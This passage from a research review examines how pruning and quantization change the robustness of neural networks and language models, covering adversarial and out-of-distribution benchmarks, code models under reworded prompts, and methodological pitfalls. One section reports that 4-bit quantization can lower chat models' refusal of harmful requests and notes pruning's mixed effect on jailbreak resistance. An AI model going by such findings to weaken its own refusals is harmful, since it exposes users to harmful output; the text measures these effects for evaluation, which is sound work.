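| DistilBERT | 66 | 82.3 | 51.2 | 89.9 | 48.1 |
| Six-layer BERT trained from scratch | 66 | 81.6 | 52.2 | 90.0 | 46.4 |

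Pruning BERT to 60% sparsity lowered its accuracy on HANS from 59.8% to 52.8%, where guessing gives 50%, but lowered its MNLI accuracy by only 0.8 points. At 20% sparsity, HANS accuracy fell by 4.3 points and MNLI accuracy did not change. At about 65 million weights, the pruned model kept more accuracy on HANS than DistilBERT or the six-layer model. Removing 28 of BERT's 144 attention heads left MNLI accuracy unchanged but lowered HANS accuracy to between 53.7% and 55.5%.

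Du and colleagues summarize the extra loss as a ratio:

$$F_{\mathrm{bias}} = \frac{(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{dev}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})/\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{dev}} \text{ of the compressed model}}{(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{dev}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}})/\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{dev}} \text{ of BERT}},$$

where "dev" is the ordinary development set and "OOD" the adversarial one. For 60% sparsity on HANS, it is 0.367/0.290, or 1.27, so the relative drop is 27% larger than BERT's. On a fact-checking task the ratio was only 1.07. The two adversarial sets there have 712 examples each, and the losses of one or two points amount to about a dozen examples or fewer.

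To find the cause, Du and colleagues divided the MNLI development set into examples that a model can solve with shortcuts and harder examples. The accuracy gap between the two groups was 16.1 points at 40% sparsity and 22.7 at 85%. Hooker and colleagues similarly found that pruning an image classifier hurts it most on ambiguous images.

### Large models compressed without retraining

Developers usually compress a finished large language model in a single pass, with at most a small sample of text for calibration, because retraining billions of weights takes a lot of compute. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on three models with 13 billion weights each: Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna.

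The study used two quantization methods. GPTQ works layer by layer and adjusts the weights to offset rounding error, while AWQ uses activations to find and protect the most important weights. The study also compared three pruning methods, each of which zeroed two of every four consecutive weights: magnitude pruning; Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of weight and input activation; and SparseGPT, which also updates the remaining weights.

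The table shows the change in score, on a scale of 0 to 100, from the dense 13-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat. MMLU is a standard test of knowledge. The adversarial text comes from AdvGLUE++, a fixed set of altered sentences, and the last column covers prompts with misleading worked examples.

| Version | MMLU | Adversarial text | Out-of-distribution text | Misleading examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
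| 8-bit, AWQ | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 8-bit, GPTQ | 0.0 | −0.3 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| Magnitude pruning, 50% | −19.2 | +9.0 | −7.5 | −14.3 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | −13.3 | +3.1 | −7.9 | −16.8 |
| Wanda, 50% | −17.9 | +2.4 | −14.3 | −16.4 |
| Dense model with 7 billion weights | −6.4 | +9.1 | +8.4 | −9.4 |

Quantization to 8 bits barely changed the scores, as with image classifiers. Pruning lowered the score on out-of-distribution text by 5 to 29 points in all nine combinations of model and method, but raised the score on adversarial text in eight of them. The largest gain was 16.5 points, for Vicuna pruned with Wanda, although that model lost 19 points on MMLU.

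These gains are weak evidence of robustness. Every model was tested on the same altered sentences, so nobody searched for sentences that fool the pruned versions. AdvGLUE++ also counts refusals and wrongly formatted answers as errors, so a model can gain points by answering more often. The smaller dense model's nine-point lead over the larger one suggests that the score measures something besides resistance to attack.

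At 4 bits, Llama 2 Chat lost less than five points on every trust measure that Hong and colleagues tested, and it gained more than five on fairness and ethics. At 3 bits, the model quantized with GPTQ lost about 8 points on MMLU and about 30 on out-of-distribution text. It no longer followed the format instructions, and produced fragments such as "neg" where the prompt asked for "negative". Much of the 30-point loss may therefore reflect poor instruction-following rather than failure to understand unfamiliar text.

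AWQ did better at 3 bits, losing about 3 points on MMLU and at most 5 on adversarial or out-of-distribution text, but it dropped significantly on misleading examples. Its results also depended on the calibration text. With three random samples of that text, its out-of-distribution score was 6.1 points above, 3.0 below and 1.2 below the dense model's. A single calibration run at this precision can therefore make compression seem helpful or harmful by chance.

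Lu (2025), in *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision*, also found that the effect of quantization on adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness, among other properties, varied with both the compression ratio and the method. Letting versions of the same model at different precisions vote on the answer improved results by up to 5.8%. Bernhard and colleagues had used a similar ensemble for image classifiers, but it offered no protection against an attacker who knew how it worked.

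### Code models and reworded prompts

In *Smaller = Weaker?*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025) reported that quantized models are often more robust than the originals when writing code. They tested 12 models with 350 million to 33 billion weights from the LLaMA, DeepSeek, CodeGen and StarCoder families, quantized to 8 and 4 bits with the bitsandbytes library. The tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, and from versions of both with more test cases. A model solves a problem if its program passes all the tests.

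They changed the English part of each prompt in three ways:

1. Switch up to five letters to upper case.
2. Replace some words with random synonyms, each with a probability of 15%.
3. Translate the text into German and back.

None of these methods searches for a change that fools the model, so the experiment measures average robustness, although Fang and colleagues call the changes adversarial attacks. They compared the drops in the share of problems solved with a relative robustness score:

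$$\mathrm{RRS} = \frac{\text{original model's drop}}{\text{quantized model's drop}} .$$

A value above 1 means that the quantized model lost less accuracy than the original, but the original may still solve more of the changed problems. For example, if the original falls from 60% to 58% and the quantized model from 57% to 56%, the value is 2, but the original is still ahead.

The quantized model had the smaller drop in 65 of 126 comparisons, the original in 54, and seven were ties. If quantization made no difference, the quantized model would still win at least 65 of the 119 decided comparisons by chance almost one time in five. The comparisons also overlap, because the extended test sets reuse the same problems. The quantized models won 43 of 72 comparisons on MBPP but only 22 of 54 on HumanEval. The paper's abstract gives their overall share of wins, 51.59%, but its conclusion gives 59.72%,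 which is the share on MBPP alone.

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a few of them can produce a large score. A score of 5 could mean that the original lost five problems and the quantized model one. Size mattered more consistently, at least within the LLaMA family. On MBPP, the 1-billion-weight model had a smaller drop than its original in all six comparisons after quantization, while the 8-billion-weight model had a larger one in all six. Among the DeepSeek models, however, the middle-sized one gained most from quantization. On unchanged prompts, 8-bit quantization lowered performance by 0.36% on average and 4-bit by 1.19%. Fang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Wei and colleagues that found quantized code models about as robust as the originals.

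Fang and colleagues also added random noise to the models' weights, and most quantized models withstood more of it. However, they added noise only to parameters that can receive gradients. Weights that bitsandbytes stores as integers normally cannot, so the noise may have missed most of the quantized models' weights.

### Scoring and batching

Differences of a few answers can also come from the testing procedure. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, compared eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits. In one test, the model had to choose between a correct answer and a made-up one. 4-bit quantization raised the accuracy of the largest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, by 9.8 points when they scored each answer by the average log-probability of its text. But when the model had to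 pick a letter instead, quantization lowered its accuracy by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 after averaging over both orders of the options.

Some of this difference arises because 4-bit quantization changed which answer position the models preferred. Reordering the options is a harmless change to the prompt, so a model whose answer depends on the order is not robust to it.

Abbas and colleagues also found that the answers of models quantized to 8 bits with bitsandbytes depend on which other prompts are in the same batch. In six models, rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantization did. The 4-bit format did not have this problem. Fang and colleagues used the same library, so if they ran their prompts in batches, some of the small differences they found at 8 bits may be noise from batching.

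### Refusal of harmful requests

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and compression can alter this behaviour even if ordinary accuracy barely changes. Abbas and colleagues tested eight small models. At 4 bits, four of them refused significantly less often, by up to 18.5 points, and none refused significantly more often. At 8 bits, only SmolLM2-1.7B's refusal rate changed significantly, rising by 10.2 points.

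The measured average effect depends on how refusals are detected. A search for typical refusal phrases showed a refusal rate 4.7 points lower at 4 bits. After calibration against labels from two human annotators, harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points. These are different quantities, since a response that does not refuse can still fail to help, but detection errors matter too. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests at both precisions, but the search detects 90% of refusals before quantization and 80% after because their wording has changed. The measured refusal rate then falls from 81% to 72%, although the true rate is still 90%.

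Other studies conflict. Abbas and colleagues report that Kharinaev and colleagues (2026) and Kadadekar (2026) found losses that depended on the model and partly on the quantization method, while Prasad and Pal (2026) found 4-bit quantization almost neutral for most models. Prasad and Pal saw larger effects from the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. In 2024 experiments by Hong and colleagues, more extreme compression did more damage. Llama 2 Chat quantized to 3 bits with GPTQ responded to 80% of prompts that test for toxic output, compared with 10% to 60% for the versions with more bits.

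*Securing LLMs in the Wild*, a 2026 survey of models on edge devices, argues that quantization and pruning both weaken refusal, but its own experiment does not show this for quantization. The survey tested six models at full precision and at 4 bits on ten harmful prompts each, and no model's number of refusals changed by more than one. Two models refused one more prompt at 4 bits, one refused one fewer, and two did not change. The sixth, a Llama model, was already quantized to 4 bits in the "full precision" test. The least safe model refused two prompts before quantization and three after.

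The survey argues that safety training depends on a small set of specialized weights, which pruning may remove because they matter little for ordinary text, but it ran no pruning experiment. Hasan and colleagues, cited by Hong and colleagues, found that unstructured pruning without fine-tuning made models more resistant to attempts to bypass refusal. The evidence on pruning is therefore mixed.

### Transfer attacks on quantized language models

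The survey also states, without a citation, that transfer attacks often succeed more against quantized models than against dense ones. The preceding sentence cites a 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues, *Quantization aware attack*, whose subtitle refers to "enhancing transferable adversarial attacks by model quantization". Judging by the title, the attacker computes the perturbation on the quantized model, so the paper probably provides little evidence about attacks on quantized targets.

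The survey ran no transfer attacks, and evidence from smaller networks is mixed. Transferred perturbations hurt Galloway and colleagues' binarized networks more than their full-precision one, but in Bernhard and colleagues' experiments, perturbations transferred poorly between networks of different precision. For language models, the closest thing to a transfer test is AdvGLUE++, which uses a fixed set of sentences. The 8-bit versions of Llama 2 Chat scored within 0.3 points of the dense model on it.

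## Design choices that make studies disagree

In 2018, Guo et al. noted that two other groups had pruned networks at about the same time and reached opposite conclusions about robustness. In 2023, Pavlitska et al. found an even split among studies of pruning alone. Guo et al. and Jordao and Pedrini had reported that pruning improves robustness to attack, while Wang, Ding et al. and Gui et al. had reported that it reduces robustness. Studies of quantization without adversarial training were also split one to one, with Wijayanto et al. reporting a gain and Lin et al. a loss.

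We can conclude little from a tie of this kind because the studies on each side used different methods. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that the two studies favouring pruning included considerably more experiments, but that neither reported PGD results and both retrained their networks after pruning. The choice of attack and the use of retraining are only two of the design choices that could make studies disagree.

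### Attack strength

Jordao and Pedrini tested networks against FGSM and proposed filter pruning as a defence. Wang, Ding and colleagues attacked normally trained networks with PGD, and according to Pavlitska and colleagues, neither the dense nor the pruned networks withstood it. Both results can be right, because FGSM takes only one gradient step and leaves some accuracy to compare, while PGD at a full budget leaves almost none.

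Merkle and colleagues criticize Guo and colleagues for drawing conclusions from one attack budget and one pruning method. They attacked the same ResNet-18 networks with PGD at four budgets. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the dense network, in percentage points.

| Sparsity | 0.125/255 | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.4 | +1.0 | +1.6 | +3.0 |
| 75% | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.0 | −0.1 |
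| 87.5% | 0.0 | −0.6 | −2.8 | −9.0 |
| 93.75% | −2.4 | −5.9 | −12.4 | −19.0 |

At 87.5% sparsity, a study that tested only the smallest attack budget would find that pruning has no effect, while one that tested only the largest would find a loss of nine points. The budget can also change which network does better. At 75% sparsity, the pruned network was 1.3 points ahead of the dense one when the attacker could change 20 pixels, but 1.5 points behind when the attacker could change 70.

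The type of attack also matters. In reinforcement-learning experiments by Pedley and colleagues, pruning helped less, and less consistently, against attacks that used an estimate of future reward than against two of the other attacks they tested.

Attack strength does not explain every conflict between studies. Wang, Ding and colleagues found pruned networks less robust than dense ones under FGSM, while Guo and colleagues found them more robust under the same attack.

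### The dense network used for comparison

Ye and colleagues found that a small robust network is better obtained by pruning a large one than by training a small one. Shen and colleagues found the opposite for photographs from a new source, where a plain ResNet-18 beat every network they had pruned to its size. Both compared pruned networks with dense ones of equal size, but those dense networks had very different histories. Ye and colleagues trained theirs adversarially from random weights, and the smallest ones failed to learn. The ResNet-18 of Shen and colleagues started from ImageNet weights, so its training had hardly any way to fail. (The tests differed as well, so this is a guess at the cause.)

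The other common baseline is the original dense network, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion about a pruned network. Chen and colleagues reported both comparisons. At 90% sparsity and the best epoch, their Flying Bird network was 0.1 points less robust than the original dense ResNet-18 and 4.2 points more robust than a dense network with as few weights. This result could accurately be described as pruning leaving robustness almost unchanged or as pruning adding about four points.

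### The kind of pruning

Ye and colleagues found little support for robust lottery tickets, whereas Wang, Liao and colleagues found tickets that came close to the dense network. Pavlitska and colleagues report that Wang's group attributes the difference to the pruning method. Wang's group removed individual weights over several rounds, ranking all the network's weights together, while Ye's group removed filters.

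This explanation combines two changes, one in what gets removed and the other in whether the layers compete with each other. Merkle and colleagues varied them separately on normally trained networks. The table shows the clean accuracy (%) of their ResNet-18 at 16-fold compression. A kernel is the part of a filter that is applied to one input channel.

| Removed units, smallest first | Ranked across the network | Ranked within each layer |
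|---|---|---|
| Single weights | 86.0 | 85.2 |
| Kernels | 81.6 | 79.3 |
| Filters | 66.6 | 76.9 |

The size of the removed units affected accuracy more than the ranking used to choose them, which barely mattered for single weights. Pruning whole filters is therefore the likelier cause of the disagreement about lottery tickets. However, the comparison measured only clean accuracy, and nobody has repeated it with adversarially trained tickets.

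"Filter pruning" covers methods that give very different results. At 64-fold compression, clean accuracy was 61.5% after removing random filters and 42.4% after removing the smallest filters in each layer.

### Retraining and rewinding

Hooker and colleagues found that pruned networks lose far more accuracy on noisy images than on clean ones. Diffenderfer and colleagues found no such loss at even higher sparsity when they pruned in many rounds and rewound the weights or the learning rate. The difference persisted when Diffenderfer and colleagues changed only the pruning and retraining procedure in their own experiments. But they used CIFAR-10 and Hooker and colleagues used ImageNet, so rewinding may not fully explain the gap between the two papers.

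Retraining can affect results even when a paper treats it as a detail. Shen and colleagues also tested their pruned networks against adversarial attacks on about 280 Amazon product photographs. The table shows accuracy under PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.004, about 1/255, for four networks pruned to 11.2 million weights.

| Network | Weights removed | Learning rate when retraining | Dense | Pruned |
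|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 47% | 0.001, later 0.0001 | 0.4 | 32.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 74% | 0.001, later 0.0001 | 1.8 | 17.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 53% | 0.0001 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 81% | 0.0001 | 5.0 | 0.0 |

Both networks retrained at the higher learning rate became much more robust, and neither of the other two did. Shen and colleagues had fine-tuned every dense network at the lower rate, so the gains may come from the new training schedule and have little to do with pruning. Retraining the dense ResNet-34 at the higher rate would show whether the schedule explains them. Shen and colleagues suggest that ResNet-152 did badly because it is large and lost so many weights, but ResNet-101 lost a larger share than ResNet-50 and still gained robustness.

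There is independent evidence that the learning rate can affect robustness. When Barsbey and colleagues raised the initial learning rate of a small, unpruned digit classifier, its $\ell_\infty$ robustness improved at first. The benefit disappeared once the higher rates began to concentrate the weights in a few neurons.

Both favourable studies retrained, which Pavlitska and colleagues take as further confirmation that skipping retraining weakens robustness. Two studies are weak evidence for that, and retraining is clearly not sufficient to preserve robustness, since Merkle and colleagues retrained after every round and still saw large losses.

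### Augmentation and adversarial training

Liebenwein and colleagues found that DeeplabV3 tolerated far less pruning on corrupted images than on clean ones. Varghese and colleagues, whose work Pavlitska and colleagues review, pruned and quantized the related DeepLabv3+ and found the compressed network more robust to corruption than the original. The title of the Varghese paper refers to "joint optimization" for compression and corruption robustness, which suggests that they trained for both. If the original network did not get the same training, its lower robustness is weak evidence about the effect of compression.

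On CIFAR-10, Liebenwein and colleagues varied only whether the training and retraining data included corrupted images. Including them removed most of the extra harm from weight pruning.

Adversarial training can reverse the effect of pruning on robustness, even within a single study. Wang, Ding and colleagues found that pruning made normally trained networks less robust, but that mild pruning made a PGD-trained network slightly more robust. Pedley and colleagues, however, found that pruning improved robustness both with and without adversarial training.

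The amount of adversarial training also varies between papers, and small amounts have large effects. Barsbey and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with different shares of adversarial images in each batch. At a budget of 2/255, accuracy under attack was 11.1% with no adversarial images, 33.3% with 5% and 51.0% with 50%. Most pruning effects in the literature are smaller than the gain from the first 5%, so two studies that both report "adversarial training" may not be comparable.

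### The range of sparsity

Mitra and colleagues concluded that pruning does not harm corruption robustness, but they tested only up to 70% sparsity. Hooker and colleagues measured large losses at 90%.

The pruning levels a study tests can change its conclusion. Under the same PGD attack, Shen and colleagues' ResNet-101 had an accuracy of 1.8% before pruning, 27.8% with 45% of the weights removed, 17.4% with 74% removed and 0.7% with 89% removed. Researchers would recommend pruning as a defence or warn against it depending on whether they reported only the 45% version or only the 89% version. The learning-rate problem affects all these results, but it cannot explain the drop from 27.8% to 0.7%, because Shen and colleagues used the same schedule for all three pruned versions.

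### The scale of weights and scores

Guo and colleagues found that moderately sparse networks are more robust, but Barsbey and colleagues found that compressible networks are less robust. Barsbey and colleagues separated compressibility from the overall size of the weights by fixing that size in their fully connected networks and using a sparsity penalty that ignores it for ResNet-18. Pruning normally reduces the overall size of the weights, at least until retraining, so smaller weights could explain part of the gains Guo and colleagues saw.

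For quantized networks, the scale of the output scores matters more. It probably explains why Bernhard and colleagues found no gradient masking in networks with binary weights, while Gupta and Ajanthan found a great deal.

The scale of a network's scores can also distort a robustness measure. Some studies report the difference between the loss under attack and the clean loss. For example, a two-class network might score the correct class 2 points above the other on a clean image and 1 point below it after an attack. The logistic loss then rises from 0.13 to 1.31, a gap of 1.19. Doubling all the scores leaves every prediction the same but increases the gap to 2.11. Barsbey and colleagues used this gap only as a second measure beside accuracy, and the two measures agreed for their Swin Transformer.

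### The metric

Two researchers with identical data can reach opposite conclusions about which network is more robust if they use different metrics. Suppose a dense network has 94% accuracy on clean images and 74% on corrupted ones, and its pruned version has 90% and 72%. The dense network is more robust if the metric is accuracy on corrupted images, but the pruned network is more robust if the metric is the drop from clean accuracy, which is 18 points rather than 20.

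| Measure | Dense | Pruned | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on corrupted images | 74% | 72% | dense |
| Points lost to corruption | 20 | 18 | pruned |
| Share of clean accuracy kept | 79% | 80% | pruned |

The pruned network scores as more robust on two of the three measures because it has less clean accuracy to lose, but it misclassifies more corrupted images than the dense network. The dense network is therefore the better choice for a user who expects bad weather. A researcher could still reasonably use those two measures to test whether pruning does *extra* harm under corruption, as long as the raw accuracies are reported with them.

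In experiments by Shen and colleagues, a ResNet-18 with 60% of its weights removed lost 22.0 points of accuracy when tested on photographs from other sources, and the unpruned network lost 22.3. The pruned network was still 2.5 points less accurate on those photographs.

### Which explanations have direct tests

For each design choice, at least one group has changed that choice while keeping the rest of the experiment nearly the same. These experiments show that the choice can affect the result, but not that it caused a particular disagreement between two papers, because papers usually differ in several ways at once.

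| Design choice | Tested by changing one factor | Inferred from comparing papers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack strength | Budget, on the same networks (Merkle and colleagues) | Why pruning looks harmful to Wang, Ding and colleagues and harmless to Jordao and Pedrini |
| Dense baseline | Original and small dense networks, same training data and attack (Chen and colleagues) | Why Ye and Shen and their colleagues give opposite advice |
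| Kind of pruning | Unit size and ranking (Merkle and colleagues) | The dispute about robust tickets |
| Retraining | Number of rounds and type of rewinding (Diffenderfer and colleagues) | The losses on ImageNet-C, and the effect of the learning rate on pruned ResNets |
| Augmentation or adversarial training | Corrupted training images (Liebenwein and colleagues) | The opposite results for the two DeepLab networks |
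| Sparsity range | Several levels, same procedure (Merkle and colleagues) | Whether the networks of Mitra and colleagues would fail at 90% |
| Weight or score scale | Fixed weight norm (Barsbey and colleagues), rescaled scores (Gupta and Ajanthan) | Whether smaller weights explain the gains of Guo and colleagues |

Few of these tests vary two factors at once, although the factors interact. In the PGD results of Merkle and colleagues, for example, a larger budget increases the benefit of pruning at 50% sparsity but increases the harm at 87.5%.

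### Controls for a new study

A study that wants to attribute a change in robustness to compression needs at least five controls.

1. Several seeds. Merkle and colleagues trained the unpruned ResNet-18 anew for each of their nine pruning methods. These dense networks differed only in their random starting points, yet their average clean accuracy over five runs ranged from 84.4% to 86.3%. A gain of one or two points from a single pair of networks is therefore no evidence of anything.
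2. Matched clean accuracy. The pruned network should face a dense one that is equally accurate on clean images, for example one with fewer filters. If no such network is available, the authors should report clean and shifted accuracy together and avoid relying on a ratio.
3. Both dense baselines. One is the original network and the other is a dense network of the pruned size, and each should get as much training and tuning as the pruned network. That includes the extra epochs and the learning-rate schedule of the retraining phase.
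4. AutoAttack plus transfer attacks. Merkle and colleagues assumed that gradient masking is not an issue for pruned networks and used only gradient-based attacks, which leaves their odd Carlini-Wagner results for filter pruning unexplained. A transfer attack from the dense network, and one from another compressed network, are cheap checks. Normally trained networks also need small budgets, or every accuracy will be zero.
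5. A full sparsity curve. It should run from the dense network to the point where clean accuracy collapses, with clean and robust accuracy at every step and the same retraining procedure throughout.
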